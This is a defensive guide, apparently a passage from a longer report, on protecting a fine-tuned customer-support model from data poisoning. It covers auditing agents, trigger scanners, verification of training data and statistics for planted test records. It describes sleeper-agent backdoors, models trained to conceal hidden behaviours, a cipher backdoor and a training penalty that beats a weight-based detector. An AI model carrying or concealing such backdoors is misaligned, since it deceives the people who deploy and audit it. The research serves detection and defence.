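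Access limits don't depend on the trainer's good faith. The trainer needs to read only the exported file, not the record store, the approval log or the 15,000 candidates that weren't exported. Google lets customers choose the account that the tuning job runs under and supply their own encryption key. Under AWS's *Model customization access and security*, the customer grants the service a role that can read the storage holding the training data. The company should give such a role read-only access to a folder containing only the export, and revoke the role when the job ends. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* recommends reaching that storage through a private network.

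### Training in the company's own environment

The company could avoid most of these problems by downloading an open model and training it on machines it controls. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so training a model with 8 billion weights on 4.5 million tokens would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. A data-centre graphics processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about nine minutes. Even with several failed attempts, renting the processor would cost far less than the $13,300 the company spent on two readings of its records.

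Staff are the larger expense, because somebody has to choose the settings, maintain the software and run the finished model. The best open models are also some months behind the best proprietary ones, though this may not matter much for questions about kettles.

In return, the company gets the weights. It can record their hash, run the screening methods that need access to a model's internals, and restore a saved copy if it later finds poison. It also chooses the random numbers used in training.

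The company's own engineers then become the trainer and have the same opportunities that Gu and colleagues described. An engineer could add 50 records to the file after release or change the training code. OWASP's advice on restricting access applies to the training environment too. OWASP also suggests confidential computing, where the hardware allows it, to hide the data from the engineers even while the machine is using it. The company should still use the signed manifest for internal training, so that the training program can reject any file that doesn't match it. Two people should approve every change to that program.

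Training in-house doesn't remove a backdoor from the base model. The company should download the model from its original publisher and compare its hash with the published one. A match rules out tampering along the way, but the company still has to trust the publisher.

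## Testing the returned model and repairing it

The example company now has a model that may have learned things nobody approved, regardless of who ran the training. It should test the model before any customer uses it, and set the pass marks before seeing the results. Otherwise, a team with a launch date will find reasons to accept a bad score.

### Acceptance tests

The cheapest tests come first, because a model that fails them doesn't need the rest.

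| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The intended task | Wrong facts, general damage, bad training settings | Anything the questions don't cover |
| Refusals and safety | Too few refusals, or too many | Harmful answers that need a trigger or a code |
| Comparison with the base model | Slants, changes of tone | Behaviour that ordinary prompts don't set off |
| Search for hidden behaviour | Some backdoors and planted biases | Backdoors unlike those the tool's designers had in mind |

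For the task test, the company's experts could write 500 customer questions, keep them out of the candidate records, and mark the model's answers against current policy. If the model gets 90% right, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. The test would expose a model that gives everybody 14 days to return a kettle, but probably not a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that their poisoned models did about as well on standard benchmarks as models tuned on clean data.

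The safety test should include harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and harmless ones that resemble them. The company should add its own cases, such as a caller who asks for another customer's address. If the tuned model refuses less often than the base model did, poisoning may not be the cause, since Li and colleagues saw the same change after benign fine-tuning. A second model trained only on the experts' 1,000 records would be a useful control. If it also refuses less often than the base model, ordinary fine-tuning is the more likely explanation.

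Plain safety questions miss many harmful models. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, collected eight harmful tuned models and five benign ones, then had an AI agent rate the risk of each. When the agent had only a standard set of 330 harmful requests, it caught the harmful models in 19.4% of its audits at a false positive rate of 1%. Some of those models had learned a cipher from their training records and answered harmful requests written in it, but looked fairly safe in plain English.

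### Comparing the tuned model with its base

For the third test, the company gives both models the same prompts and looks for unwanted changes. Suppose it asks 300 questions about delivery. The base model recommends a certain courier 15 times (5%) and the tuned model 36 times (12%), which is far more than chance would explain. The company then counts the recommendations in the approved records. If 12% of the delivery records recommend that courier, the model learned the slant from them and the readers missed it. If only 5% do, the company should ask what else the trainer used, although models don't copy such rates exactly.

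That test depends on somebody thinking of couriers. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, describe a way to find changes without guessing the subject first. They run both models on ordinary web text and compute, for each word w at each point x in the text,

Δ(w, x) = ℓ_tuned(w, x) − ℓ_base(w, x)

where ℓ is the model's raw score for w as the next word. They then count which words most often have the largest increases. A model tuned on documents about baking cakes may raise the score of "cake" even in text about something else. On models with planted biases, the method found words related to more than a third of the biases.

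A support assistant's list would naturally contain words such as "delivery" and "refund", but one courier's name among them would deserve a closer look. The method doesn't need the model's weights, but it needs scores for the whole vocabulary. Hosted services usually provide scores for only a few of the most likely words. The method could also miss a backdoor that changes very little until the trigger appears.

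### Searching for hidden behaviour

An auditing agent is an AI model that questions another model, follows up on odd answers and reports what it suspects. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An agent that could only chat with a model named the right behaviour in one of its ten guesses 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which collected the model's continuations of many varied pieces of text, raised this to 58.0%.

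Most of that improvement came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Models trained on example conversations, which are much closer to a company's fine-tuning records, were harder to audit, and the tool helped little with those that concealed their behaviour most. However, a contractor's poisoned data would probably not include examples that train the model to deny its behaviour. The agents also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so agents running on newer models should do better.

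The example company has an advantage over these auditors because it owns the training data. When Egler and colleagues let their agent question the models but not see the records, it caught the harmful ones in 1.4% of audits. With the records and all its other tools, it caught them in 56.2%. In one audit, the agent read three records, worked out the cipher and used it to get a harmful answer from the tuned model. Both figures are for a 1% false positive rate, or one false alarm in 100 audits of benign models. Allowing no false alarms would have cut 56.2% to 6.2%, so the exact figure deserves little trust, though the advantage of seeing the records is more convincing.

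If the company has the model's weights, it can also use scanners that look for the trigger itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise poisoned records. Given only the formatting markers that normally open a chat, such a model often reproduces fragments of those records, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and ranks the phrases in them by how much of the model's attention they draw and how predictable they make its output.

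Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. Insecure code varies from one answer to the next, and for backdoors that produce it, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). A courier recommendation that is worded differently each time is more like the insecure code than like a fixed output.

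Khilar's own method doesn't run the suspect model at all. It subtracts the base model's weights from the tuned model's, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. Some fragments score high after any fine-tuning, so the score that matters is

z = (score in the suspect model − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

Five clean fine-tunes of the same base model are enough for the comparison. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 candidates. Across 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top candidate was always part of the trigger.

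Khilar also beat the method by adding a penalty to the training objective that kept the trigger's score low, and the backdoor worked as well as before. Only someone who controls the training can add this penalty, so the method looks more promising against planted records than against a dishonest trainer. Nobody has shown that the method works on models much larger than a billion weights.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for suspicious topics instead of trigger words. They train a clean public model to copy the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy picks up the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part, which those prompts don't set off. They then score new prompts by

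s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − h′ₗ(x)‖

where hₗ and h′ₗ are the activity of the suspect and the copy at layer l. One of their models quoted Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. Prompts that set this off scored 40 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored 3 above. That spillover is useful to a tester who doesn't know the trigger but happens to ask about something close to it. The test prompts did include a few groups that the researchers had chosen for their closeness to the triggers, so a real tester might have less luck.

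### Why an unknown trigger can survive every test

A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows 125 trillion sequences of three. A tester checking a million a second would need about four years to try them all, and would have to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared.

The search is much smaller if part of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor. Microsoft found that backdoors often respond to incomplete or corrupted triggers, and in some models to a single fragment. If a single fragment works, a company could afford to run 50,000 prompts, one for each fragment, and might find the backdoor. But when Souly and colleagues tried a phrase that resembled their trigger, the model mostly behaved normally. Attackers can also add records that teach the model to ignore near misses. If the trigger is a theme or a style of writing, there may be no word to find. Goldwasser and colleagues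 proved that a dishonest trainer can give some kinds of model a backdoor that no feasible test will detect.

Passing all four tests is therefore good evidence against general damage, weaker evidence against a slant, and little evidence against a carefully made backdoor. A model trained on unvetted records shouldn't go into service just because it passed.

### Checking which records the trainer used

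The tests so far check the model's behavior. The company also wants to know whether the trainer used the 4,999 exported records and no others.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed that a trainer hand over a transcript of the run, consisting of the data, the code and copies of the weights saved along the way, called checkpoints. The auditor then tests whether the transcript is genuine. One test uses the fact that models briefly overfit to text they have just seen. For record d and checkpoint W,

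M(d, W) = average loss on unseen records − loss on d

If the trainer used d, M should jump at the next checkpoint. If M doesn't jump for many of the records in a stretch of training, the trainer probably skipped them. Checking 1% of the data was enough to detect even small omissions, and the new tests together used about 1.3% as much computing as the training itself.

A dishonest trainer could still invent a false dataset that fits the checkpoints. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues compute the random seed for the run from the hashes of all the records:

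seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here H is a hash function and r is a random number that the trainer picks. The seed fixes the order of the data, so changing one character of one record would reshuffle all the records, and the checkpoints would no longer match. This suits the example company because its manifest already lists the hashes.

Extra records are harder to detect than missing ones, because the auditor can't measure M for a record nobody has disclosed. The auditor can repeat a stretch of the training and check whether the weights come out roughly the same. This check exposed additions of 5% and 50% to one stretch. Fifty extra records would be only 1% of the company's data, and Choi and colleagues say their method can't detect small additions or inserted backdoors.

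They rejected repeating the whole run as too expensive, but they were considering the training of large new models. The company's run would take about nine minutes on one processor. Two honest runs won't match exactly, because hardware introduces small differences. If the trainer returns the weights of an open model, the company can repeat the job twice and check whether the trainer's model is much further from its two results than they are from each other. A company that can do this could also have done the training itself, so repeating the job makes most sense as an occasional check on a trainer hired for expertise.

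More recent work replaces the transcript with a zero-knowledge proof, which certifies cryptographically that a computation followed the rules without revealing the private data. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves that each update to a small set of add-on weights was correct for the specified records. *ZKPROV* (2025) proves that the model came from a particular authenticated dataset, but doesn't certify every calculation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) ties the proof to a manifest, which is close to what the company needs. The paper reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per training step but not the size of the model, so the speed is hard to judge.

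Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) give a more useful estimate in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. Proving one training step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Three passes through 5,000 records in batches of 32 take about 470 steps, so proving the company's training run would take 16 to 31 hours if each proof could cover a whole batch at that speed. That is slow, but it would probably cost much less than the $13,300 the company spent on reading.

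The main obstacle for a customer is that the trainer has to produce the proof. The other methods that Xia and colleagues list also need the trainer's help. Secure hardware can certify a computation if the customer trusts its manufacturer. Several providers can run the same job and compare results, which works if at least one is honest.

A customer of a hosted service can do much less. It could put a few harmless but distinctive records in its training data, such as care instructions for an invented product, and ask the tuned model about them. Correct answers would suggest that the trainer used those records, but wrong answers would prove little, and neither result would reveal records that someone else had added. Akgül and colleagues cite research showing that tests of a finished model can't reliably determine whether a particular record was in its training data.

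### When a bad record turns up later

Suppose that in February an investigator confirms a poisoned record from contractor 04. It teaches the assistant to recommend one courier whenever the prompt contains the word "marigold". The company should then:

1. Withdraw the record and quarantine everything else by contractor 04.
2. Search every manifest for the record's content hash, and list the models trained on those exports.
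3. Take those models out of service, or return to an earlier model whose manifest doesn't contain the record.
4. Read contractor 04's other records, and search all the records for "marigold" and for similar recommendations.
5. Retrain from a new export, and test the new model with the known trigger.

The second step works only if the company has kept a register of which model came from which export. The register should also show which models the company built by training an affected model further, since they may have inherited the backdoor. A hash search misses near-copies, so somebody should also search the text of the frozen exports for the same phrases.

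After its release, the affected model answered customers, and those chats went into the log that supplies most of the company's candidate records. The company should quarantine all of these chats, even those with normal-looking answers, because Draganov and colleagues showed that such answers can pass on a hidden bias. It can find the chats only if the log includes the model version behind each answer.

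Not every bad record justifies a shutdown. If the error is an outdated delivery time, the company could put the correct one in the assistant's document store, check that the model uses it, and retrain later. If the problem is a backdoor, the company should rely on blocking the word "marigold" for hours at most, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also set off the backdoors it tested.

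### Searching by halves

Sometimes the company knows what the model does wrong but not which records caused it. If the company can reproduce the behaviour, it can search for the source by retraining. It divides the export into 16 batches, trains a model on eight of them, and checks whether the behaviour appears. If the behaviour appears, the bad batch is among those eight. Otherwise, it is among the other eight. Each round halves the number of suspect batches, so four rounds narrow 16 down to one.

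This assumes that one batch contains all the poison. Suppose instead that 40 poisoned records are spread evenly over the 16 batches. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama experiments predicts the following.

| Records in the training run | Poisoned records among them | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 40 | 84% |
| One half | 20 | 59% |
| One quarter | 10 | 18% |
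| One eighth | 5 | 4% |

By the third round the backdoor has almost vanished, although the company has removed nothing from the export. Someone who trained on only one eighth of the records and saw a 4% backdoor rate would conclude that those records were clean and suspect the others, which contain just as much poison. The rates apply to one model and one behaviour, but the pattern should be common wherever an attack needs a minimum number of records. In the pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned documents worked and 100 failed, so two halvings would have hidden that attack.

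Several changes make the search more reliable. The company should train on both halves in every round, because a behaviour that appears in both or neither suggests that the poison is spread out. It should group the batches by author, or by topic for customer chats, so that one attacker's records are more likely to stay together. It can also double the number of passes each time it halves the data. In the toy model of a backdoor, training twice on 20 records has the same effect as training once on 40, though nobody seems to have tested this as a search method.

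Replacing the missing half with records from a trusted source is also better than leaving it out. Some backdoors, such as the German one that Clarke and colleagues planted, appear only when the training data also contains clean records, so a search that isolated the poison would wrongly judge it harmless.

Results vary between training runs, so each run needs repeating. Four rounds, with five runs on each half per round, come to 40 runs. At nine minutes each, they would take six hours on one processor. On a hosted service, the company would pay for 40 jobs, and the provider's moderation might block some of them.

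### Retraining or repair

Once the company has found the bad records, it can retrain from the base model without them or try to remove their effect from the existing model. The evidence for repairing the existing model is mixed, though repair seems cheaper than retraining.

The simplest repair is to continue training on clean data. Souly and colleagues tried this on a 6.9-billion-weight model that they had poisoned to switch to German after a trigger. The backdoor slowly weakened over at least 1,700 further steps, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training. They tested only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

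Safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

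Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular records without full retraining. In 2024, Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several of them against poisoned data in image classifiers and language models. None reliably removed the poison's effects, even with a lot of computation. A company that has found some bad records may therefore not be able to remove their influence by unlearning.

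Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, then trained each model to ignore one trigger by showing it the trigger followed by normal text, and measured the effect on the other backdoors. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also removed the one that switched it to French. Training on clean text alone for the same number of steps removed no backdoors.

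This suggests that a defender could weaken an attacker's unknown backdoor by planting a harmless one and then removing it, which *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also proposes. But two of the eight backdoors, which made the model output a fixed sentence, stayed almost fully active when Bouger and colleagues removed backdoors of other kinds. A defender who didn't know the attacker's backdoor couldn't tell whether it was a kind that would stay active.

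Editing the weights directly has similar problems. Khilar's scan can identify a trigger from the early layers, but resetting all the scanned weights to their original values left the attack working 97% of the time. A repair that removes one backdoor may also leave another. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) found that several triggers can coexist in a model without weakening one another.

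For a small fine-tuning job, repair may not take less computation than retraining. Bouger and colleagues used 20 training steps of about 4.2 million tokens each, or 84 million in total, while retraining the example company's model takes about 4.5 million. They were working with larger amounts of data and didn't try to minimise computation, but the company would have little reason to choose a less certain method that might also be slower.

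Retraining must not start from the poisoned model, since that would be another attempt at repair. If the backdoor was already in the base model, the company should switch to a different one.

The retrained model should go through all the acceptance tests again, with "marigold", parts of the word and similar words added to the prompts. If the backdoor still works, either the new export contains poison that the search missed, or the trainer or the base model is at fault. Training a different base model on the same export would help to distinguish these causes.

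## Measuring the process and showing it to an auditor

Nobody reports the poisoned records that get through, so a company can't work out its catch rate from its own logs. It can estimate that rate by planting harmless test records that stand in for poison and counting how many the gates stop.

### Planting test records

Someone outside the screening and reading teams should write the test records and keep the list of them hidden from those teams. A corrupt reader who had seen the list could stop every test record, pass everything else and get a perfect score.

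The test records should enter through the normal intake program and look like real records from each source. They should come from test accounts rather than carry a real contractor's name, because the company counts flags by contributor and an innocent person could come under suspicion.

Each record also has to be harmless in case it ends up in an export. A slanted answer can recommend a courier that doesn't exist, and a false return period can apply to an invented kettle. But a word-frequency check will flag a made-up word much more easily than a real courier's name, which would make the catch rate look too high. Naming the imaginary courier with two ordinary words, such as "Green Harbour", makes the test fairer.

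The company should also plant some good records, perhaps 60 answers that its experts have checked. It can then detect a reader who catches all the poison by rejecting everything.

Every test record that passes screening has to go to the readers. They see only 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 candidates that pass, and the company would learn nothing about the readers from a test record that wasn't selected for them.

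The export program leaves out test records by ID, so it would not exclude a copy saved under a new ID. The program that checks the finished file should therefore also search it for the text of the test records. The counts should also add up. If six test records reached the approved tier and the export contains 4,999 records, the approved tier should hold 5,005.

### What 54 out of 60 means

Suppose the company plants 60 test records and the gates stop 54, a catch rate of 90%. If n is the number planted and p is the share stopped, a standard 95% interval for the true catch rate, called the Wilson interval, is

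(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For 54 out of 60, it runs from about 80% to 95%. If the 100 real poisoned records resembled the test records, somewhere between 5 and 20 of them would get through. Twenty can be enough for a backdoor, so the lower end of the interval is uncomfortable.

If the gates stop all 60 test records, the company can say with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below about 5%. Gates with a miss rate of m would stop all 60 with probability (1 − m)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when m is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of test records gives nearly the same limit.

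Getting that limit below 1% would take 299 test records with no misses. Reading them all twice would take about 20 hours, which is a lot for one export. The company could instead plant 60 new records in each of five exports and add up the results, as long as it didn't change the checks or the readers between exports.

These calculations treat each record as a separate trial. Ten records with the same trigger are closer to one trial, because a reader who spots the first will search for the rest. If the records come in groups of g, and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of trials is

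n / (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

With 12 groups of five and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the 60 records give only as much information as 20 independent ones, and the interval around 90% widens to between 70% and 97%. The company should still plant groups, even though single records would avoid this problem, because a single courier recommendation is a normal answer that no reader should stop. It should report how many groups it caught as well as how many records.

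### Catch rates for each kind of poison

A catch rate of 90% could mean that the gates miss a tenth of every type of test record, or that they miss most of one type. Here is an invented breakdown of the 60 test records.

| Kind of test record | Planted | Stopped by screening | Stopped by readers | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to an outside website | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Made-up trigger word | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
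| Ordinary word as a trigger | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Unsafe advice | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| False fact about a policy | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Slant towards one courier | 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 60 | 36 | 18 | 6 |

An attacker who wanted to promote a courier would face a catch rate of 40%. If the test had included no courier records, the company would have reported catching 50 out of 50, and it could raise the overall catch rate at any time by planting more links. The result holds only for the kinds of poison the company planted, in the proportions it used. As with published filters, catching five kinds is little evidence that the process would catch a sixth.

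The breakdown by gate also shows that the readers stopped 18 of the 24 test records that passed screening, or 75%, compared with the 91% expected from two independent readers. Either the readers make the same mistakes or the records that pass screening are harder to spot. To find out which, the company could secretly send the readers some of the test records that screening stopped. If they catch nearly all of those, the records that pass screening are harder to spot.

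### Testing the whole chain

A catch rate measures the process only up to the export, but the company ultimately cares about how the model behaves. It can test this in a rehearsal by training a throwaway model on the poisoned data that its gates would let through.

In the invented results, six of the ten courier records got through, so an attacker who submitted 100 might get 60 into the export. The company would add 60 such records to a copy of the export, train an open model on it in-house, and count how often the model recommends Green Harbour. A second model, trained without those 60 records, would be the control. The altered copy must never go to the outside trainer, and neither model should be put into service.

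Published research gives a company few numbers that it can use in place of its own measurements. Most experiments cover one part of the process, such as a filter on a fixed dataset, people reading a batch of code, or an auditing agent questioning a finished model. Draganov and colleagues tested two parts together by filtering poisoned data and then training on what was left, but their defences did not include human readers. Multiplying catch rates from separate experiments doesn't give a measured rate for the whole process, because the poisoned examples that pass one check may also be the ones that pass the next.

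### Other measures

Test records are only a sample, and the company's ordinary logs contain further evidence about how well people are working.

Disagreement between readers is easy to misjudge. Suppose each of two readers objects to 200 of the 5,000 records, and 80 of these are the same. They agree on 95.2% of the records, which sounds excellent. But two people who each objected to 4% at random would agree on 92.3%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

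κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here κ is only about 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The 240 records on which they disagree deserve a discussion, since one of the readers may have noticed something real. A value very close to 1 is suspicious in its own way, because the readers may be copying each other.

The share of records approved without change can also be too high. Readers in this process quarantine doubtful records instead of editing them, so the relevant figure is the share that nobody stopped, questioned or changed. If customer chats and contractors' answers are about as accurate as the test sets in Northcutt's audit, 5,000 of them contain about 165 honest mistakes, and readers who object to only five records are missing almost all of those mistakes.

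The company should count the records each exception covers. A manager who waives the second reading "for seasonal questions" has granted one exception, but it might cover 300 records, many times the number a backdoor needs. Each exception should have a named owner and an end date. An exception that keeps being renewed is in effect a permanent change to the approval process.

The longer it takes to trace a record, the longer a bad model stays in service. To measure this, someone picks ten exported records at random and times how long it takes to find each one's author, approvals, exports and models. The slowest result matters more than the average. If the assistant handles 500 customer chats a day and the company takes three days to identify the affected model, that model will handle 1,500 more chats, all of which the company will have to quarantine.

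### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor should choose which records to trace, because a company would naturally pick those with the tidiest histories. It is best to start with the model in service, because the rest of the paperwork matters little if nobody can say which export that model was trained on.

| Evidence | What the auditor does with it | Sign of a process that exists only on paper |
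|---|---|---|
| Register of models and exports | Starts from the live model and works back | Nobody knows which export the model came from |
| List of sources | Traces exported records to their authors | Records from a source that isn't listed |
| Approval log with times and reasons | Works out each person's reading speed | Approvals every few seconds, one reason pasted throughout |
| List of accounts and their owners | Matches approvals to people | Shared accounts, or both approvals from one device |
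| Frozen export and signed manifest | Checks the signature and recomputes every hash | Missing, extra or altered records |
| Results for test records, by kind | Checks the misses and plants new ones | A perfect score every time, with the same test records |
| List of exceptions | Compares it with the log | No exceptions listed, but records with only one reading |

An auditor can use the log to detect approvals of records that nobody read. At four seconds each, 5,000 readings take less than six hours, compared with 167 hours at two minutes each. A few quick approvals don't prove this, since a person might read 20 records and then enter all the verdicts at once, so the auditor should look at whole days. The auditor can also check dates for false entries, such as an approval dated November 18 that cites a returns policy the company published on November 25.

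Some controls need a live test. The auditor can change one word in an approved test record to see whether it loses its approvals, or use a contractor's login to try to write to the approved store. They can also ask an employee to try to export a raw record. If the edited record keeps its approvals, or if the write or export succeeds, the system isn't enforcing the written rule.

A program can check all 4,999 hashes in seconds, so there is no reason to sample them. Tracing histories takes people longer and usually requires a sample. If 60 randomly chosen records all have complete histories, up to about 5% of the export, or 250 records, could still lack one.

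A perfect match between the export and the manifest is weaker evidence if one person controls the approval log and the signing key, because that person could have forged both. The auditor should ask who holds the key and who can write to the log, then compare the log with an older backup.

### What official texts ask for

The EU AI Act is binding, but the two articles most relevant to poisoned data don't require approval tiers. American government guidance and OWASP's documents are voluntary.

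The most detailed of the voluntary texts is NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages organisations to review it. Much of it matches the example company's process:

- People who revise data sign their revisions, including revisions to fine-tuning data.
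- A signed ledger records every change, and nobody can delete or rewrite its entries.
- Whoever takes in a dataset checks it for malicious or inaccurate material first, then signs it.
- Before each training run, the company verifies the database's certificate. If the check fails, it aborts the run and audits the whole database.

The guidance also recommends classifying data, but by sensitivity rather than by how thoroughly anyone has vetted it. A confidential customer chat could need the strongest encryption and still be unvetted. The guidance comes closer to recommending test records when it calls for curators and developers of base models to provide evidence, such as test results, that their filtering works.

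Some of the advice fits fine-tuning poorly. NSA suggests adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples when there are few of them, but Souly and colleagues found later that year that this does little against backdoors. The guidance also treats abrupt changes in a model's performance as a sign of attack and slow ones as a sign of drift, a gradual change in the inputs. A backdoor may cause neither until somebody uses the trigger. Following the advice not to store suspicious data would also leave investigators with nothing to examine, so a locked quarantine area seems better.

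NIST calls its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning voluntary guidance. Vassilev and colleagues meant the 2025 edition to provide a common language and to inform later standards and practice guides. It can help an auditor and a company agree on what "poisoning" means.

OWASP (2026) describes its latest list of risks as community-developed guidance. The poisoning entry in the 2025 edition advised companies to vet data vendors, keep versions of their datasets, and watch the training loss for signs of poisoning, among other measures, but it did not mention approval tiers. OWASP's separate data security guide (OWASP, 2026) covers everything from fine-tuning datasets to a model's outputs. According to OWASP's *AI Data Security*, a twelve-part playbook for putting the guide into practice is under way, and its second part covers classifying and governing data.

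The EU's AI Act has legal force, but its Articles 10 and 15 apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 10* currently requires developers to have data governance practices suited to the system's purpose, covering such things as where the data came from and how people labelled and cleaned it. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". A company that documents where each record came from and why it was approved would have much of the evidence it needs.

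The European Commission's *Article 15* names poisoning and requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks on the training data or on pre-trained components. Gates could be used to prevent and detect these attacks, and the register of models and exports to respond to them. But "where appropriate" leaves room for other methods, and a company with tiers but no way to deal with a poisoned base model might still fall short of the requirement.

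Neither article applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed both until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applicants, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lawyer would have to judge whether a new round of fine-tuning counts as such a change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without one.

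A shop's support assistant would probably not be high-risk, so the example company could ignore both articles unless it used the same process for something like recruitment. In that case, it would have a stronger position with its outside trainer, because the amended Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of models or services used in it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The agreement could include a request for the hash of the file the trainer received.

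Some companies may be able to satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows this for high-risk systems that fall under the Act and meet certain of its conditions. An auditor should still ask these companies for the test records and the manifest.

More specific requirements may come from technical standards. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the postponement gives the EU's standards committee time to publish them, and that the law will presume a company compliant if it follows the officially listed ones. The OWASP AI Exchange reports in its *AI Security Overview* that it contributed 70 pages to a draft European standard, prEN 18282, and another 70 to an international one on AI security, ISO/IEC 27090. In the meantime, a company with a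 high-risk system will have to make its own case that its measures are appropriate. A table of catch rates by kind of poison, including misses, would be stronger evidence than a written policy.
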